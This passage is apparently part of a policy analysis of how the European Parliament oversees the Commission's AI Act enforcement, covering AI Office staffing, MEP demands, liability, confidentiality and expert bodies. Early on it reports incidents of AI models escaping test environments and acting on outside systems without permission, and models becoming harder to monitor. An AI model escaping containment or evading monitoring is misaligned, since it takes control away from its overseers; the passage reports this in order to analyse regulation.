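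The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The small firm selling recruitment software can therefore tell the office if a developer gives it too little information about a model. The whistleblower tool partly replaces the commitment not to retaliate against workers, which the chairs dropped from the final code, but it doesn't protect workers from losing their jobs if they report something.

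The AI Office later sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments or acted on outside systems without permission. It asked about every containment breach, any effect on the EU, and the resulting changes to the companies' risk assessment and their safety and security practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a news report cited in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

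The Commission may not be able to punish a company for such an incident. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which makes it unclear whether the Act applies to at least one of the incidents, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of AI systems, which hardly describes a model escaping by accident.

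The Commission can get round part of this problem. Both companies have models on the market, and they must assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models regardless of what happened in a laboratory. They have also signed the code, which commits them to reporting on a model's safety before release. The question about what they have changed since the incidents therefore has a stronger legal basis than the question about the incidents themselves. If a company learned that its safeguards were weak and changed nothing, the Commission could treat that as a breach of Article 55.

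### Forty people

The AI Office's safety unit, which does much of this work, has hardly grown. Virkkunen told Müller in June that it had more than 40 people, Stan (2026) reported 36 in late July in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and the New York Times reported about 40 in September. The counts may include different people, but all are far below the 100 that the chairs of the code's safety chapter asked for.

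The chairs had assumed that the rules on systemic risk would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. With 40 people, the unit would then have about three to eight for each company, including staff who answer letters, manage others or brief commissioners.

The Commission has filled one important gap by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, after struggling to find one. Its reply to Müller remains the most specific public answer an MEP has obtained on resources, but it did not include a target for the unit's size. Without a target, MEPs who complain that forty is too few can't show that the Commission has fallen short of its own plans.

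### What MEPs have demanded

The most awkward criticism for the Commission came from Axel Voss, who belongs to the same German party as its president, Ursula von der Leyen. According to Uuk's summary, Voss told a Politico podcast in early autumn that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. He had already objected to what the chairs had written when he signed the March 2025 letter and the questions that July, but he was now criticising how the Commission used its powers.

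He spoke only about two months after those powers took effect. The office had already sent its first requests, and an investigation that can withstand a court challenge usually takes much longer than two months. But companies were releasing new models every few months, so if the Commission worked at the usual pace of EU competition cases, it would be judging models that hardly anyone still used.

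Two other MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined civil society groups and researchers in an open letter to the European Council, the body of member states' heads of government. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow up its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers tell it, such as how much computing power they used or their test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

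The second demand is the better one. A fine is only justified if the Commission finds a breach, and it will find few if it has to take a company's word for its results. But it was odd to address the demand to the European Council, which has no more power over an individual case than Parliament does. Its members could help with money and experts, and they could tell the Commission that they would support it in a dispute with Washington, which may have been what the signatories wanted.

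#### The plenary debate of October

Parliament held a full debate on global AI governance on 22 October. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, describes broad support for international cooperation, including with the United States and China, but much less agreement on rules in Europe.

McNamara said the EU had to talk to people it disagreed with, including China. Sergey Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" like those on arms control. Voss proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before release, notification of incidents and liability rules. In the EU, Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents, but outside inspectors with a right to enter laboratories around the world would be new.

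Arba Kokalari, by contrast, said the Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind. Voss, Kokalari and von der Leyen's party all belong to the same political group. Members of the group the Commission depends on most are therefore telling it both that its enforcement is too weak and that Europe regulates too much.

Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, responded to MEPs. He could explain the EU's diplomacy and listed the forums in which it discusses AI, but Virkkunen is responsible for the AI Office. The debate was about a global treaty that may be needed in the future, which also gave MEPs little chance to ask how many companies had replied to the August requests.

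#### Liability

MEPs also want people to be able to claim compensation when AI harms them. A fine punishes a company but pays nothing to the person harmed, as Benifei pointed out in an interview that Soares cites. The Commission had proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped people make such claims. Under certain conditions, courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and presumed that a provider's fault had caused the damage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

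The proposed directive would have let individuals, as well as authorities, enforce the rules. At present, a job applicant marked down by a biased recruitment tool can complain to an authority and hope that it acts. Under the directive, the applicant could have sued and perhaps obtained documents that MEPs and journalists will never see. This would have been a useful check on a regulator with forty people in its safety unit, although few rejected applicants can afford to sue a large company.

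The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025. MEPs have since asked it in writing to revive the directive, and Uuk reports that some have proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the Act. In the October debate, Síkela blamed the member states, saying there had been "big reluctance" in the Council and no prospect of an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already address some of the same issues.

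His account leaves out Parliament's part in the withdrawal. In May 2025, IMCO voted by 32 to 15 to reject the proposed AI liability directive as premature, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Voss, Parliament's rapporteur on the directive, wanted to keep it. In December 2025, the legal affairs committee decided against taking the Commission to court over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. MEPs who now call for liability rules are asking the Commission to revive what IMCO voted to reject.

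### What MEPs can see of an open case

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and public security, and it contains no exception for Parliament.

There are good reasons to keep details of enforcement confidential. A company's account of how its model got out of a test environment could help another model, or a hacker, do the same. Companies will also give shorter, more guarded answers if they expect a committee to read them out. And a company under investigation has a right to defend itself before anyone announces that it broke the law.

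Article 78 protects information that the Commission obtains from companies. It doesn't obviously cover facts about the Commission's own work, such as how many requests for information it has sent, how many companies replied on time or how many models it has evaluated. MEPs could ask for these figures in a written question every few months. The answers would show whether the AI Office had gone beyond requesting information, but not whether it had been too lenient with a particular company.

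The Commission can also choose to share more. It published the main subjects of its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody has suggested that this harmed the investigation. A 2010 agreement with Parliament also allows it to show MEPs confidential documents, which it has sometimes done. In January 2021, it let them read a contract with the vaccine maker CureVac in a supervised room, though with many passages blacked out. MEPs can't publicly quote documents they read on these terms, so this kind of access is better for reassuring them than for holding anyone to account.

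In the working group's closed meetings, officials could explain in general terms why they had questioned one company and not another, but they would still have to leave out most of what the companies had told them.

The outcome of a case may also remain unpublished. The omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its main decisions on AI systems, but the Act's articles on general-purpose models contain no such duty. The Commission would surely announce a large fine. MEPs would most want to know if it had looked into a company's safety tests, received unconvincing answers and taken no further action, but the Commission would have less reason to announce that.

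An MEP who suspects this can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can inspect the Commission's files. The Ombudsman can say whether the Commission handled the matter properly, without revealing the files' contents. The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to reopen a case, and would probably hesitate to question a technical judgement about a model.

#### Why MEPs cannot direct a case

Even if Parliament were fully informed, it could not tell the Commission which companies to fine, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any other institution. MEPs can criticise the Commission's priorities, but if they pressed for a penalty against a named company, they might help that company argue in court that the Commission had prejudged the case.

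In November 2014, Parliament passed a resolution, plainly about Google, that asked the Commission to consider separating search engines from their owners' other businesses. The Commission continued its own competition case and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, but didn't break up the company.

This independence protects companies from a political majority that dislikes them, and some MEPs dislike the American companies. It protects them less from pressure inside the Commission, where the commissioners who decide on a fine also worry about trade with the United States. MEPs cannot know whether such worries influenced a decision unless an official tells them.

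### The scientific panel and the advisory forum

The Act set up two expert bodies that know more about enforcement than Parliament does, and neither reports to it.

The Commission appointed the independent experts on the scientific panel in June 2026. The panel helps the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its powers against the provider, after informing the AI Board. The panel met Virkkunen on 9 October and then contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission. On 23 November the AI Office briefed the panel on the first enforcement actions.

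The experts also began planning their work on particular risks. Their list contains the four risks that every signatory of the code must assess, but it groups harmful manipulation with "socio-technical risks". That category could include discrimination, which the code lets companies dismiss after some analysis. If the panel decided that biased models posed a systemic risk, the AI Office would find it hard to accept a company's mere claim that they didn't. The panel could therefore support the negotiators' position of March 2025 in a way that MEPs could not, but it isn't obliged to.

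The advisory forum has a broader membership, drawn from industry, civil society and academia, and advises the Commission and the AI Board. On 16 November it elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology, who criticised the code's third draft for moving discrimination to the optional list. At the same meeting the AI Office described its enforcement activities and asked members for ideas about AI companions and AI agents.

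Lázaro Cabrera can now regularly question the AI Office, with more authority than she had as one of about a thousand participants in the code. But the forum only gives advice, and the AI Office proposed the topics for its first discussions. MEPs can read the yearly report that the Act requires the forum to publish on its activities, and they can invite the forum's co-chairs or members of the panel to a committee. Article 78 would still limit what those invited could say about a company, but they could tell MEPs whether the AI Office listens to its own experts.

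### The resolution of 12 November 2026

Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution calls for a larger role for Parliament, closer parliamentary scrutiny of AI's effects on democracy and fundamental rights, and regular assessments of AI's risks and opportunities.

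The text, which Parliament wrote on its own initiative, does not bind the Commission or change the Act or the AI Office's powers. Under the 2010 agreement, the Commission should tell Parliament in writing within three months, so by mid-February 2027, what it has done about any specific requests.

Much of the text has little to do with developers of general-purpose models. MEPs want humans to keep control of how the EU institutions use AI, and want those institutions to prefer European tools. They also call for reforming European electoral law and for new fundamental rights, such as protection of a person's likeness, as EUbusiness reports. Either reforming electoral law or changing the Charter of Fundamental Rights would need the agreement of all the member states.

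The AI observatory is more practical, because Parliament can set it up within its own administration. The rapporteur, the Greek MEP Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, gave the most detailed description of it in his draft report of March 2026, *Σχέδιο έκθεσης σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Kefalogiannis, 2026). He wanted a permanent unit of analysts to serve all committees, help them scrutinise how the EU applies its AI laws, and preserve what Parliament learns. The unit would have no regulatory or enforcement powers and should not duplicate the AI Office's work.

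Such a unit could reduce the working group's heavy dependence on a few MEPs who negotiated the Act. Parliament loses their knowledge when they leave, as it did with Tudorache, Clune and Vitanov. Permanent staff could compare each answer from the Commission with the previous one and help MEPs ask more precise questions about testing. But MEPs want the unit to cost nothing extra, so Parliament would have to staff it with people who already have other work.

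Kefalogiannis also proposed in his draft that the chair of the AI Board invite the observatory to the Board's meetings. This would have been the most valuable part of his proposal for overseeing enforcement. The AI Office has to consult the Board before it evaluates a model, so an observer from Parliament could have learned of a serious case early. Neither EUbusiness nor The Brussels Times mentions the invitation in its account of the adopted text.

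An invitation would not give the observatory a permanent seat. Article 65 lets the Board invite other EU bodies and experts case by case, when a subject is relevant to them, so it could leave the observatory out when discussing a particular company. If the Board did invite the observatory's analysts, they would have to keep what they heard confidential, even from the MEPs they worked for.
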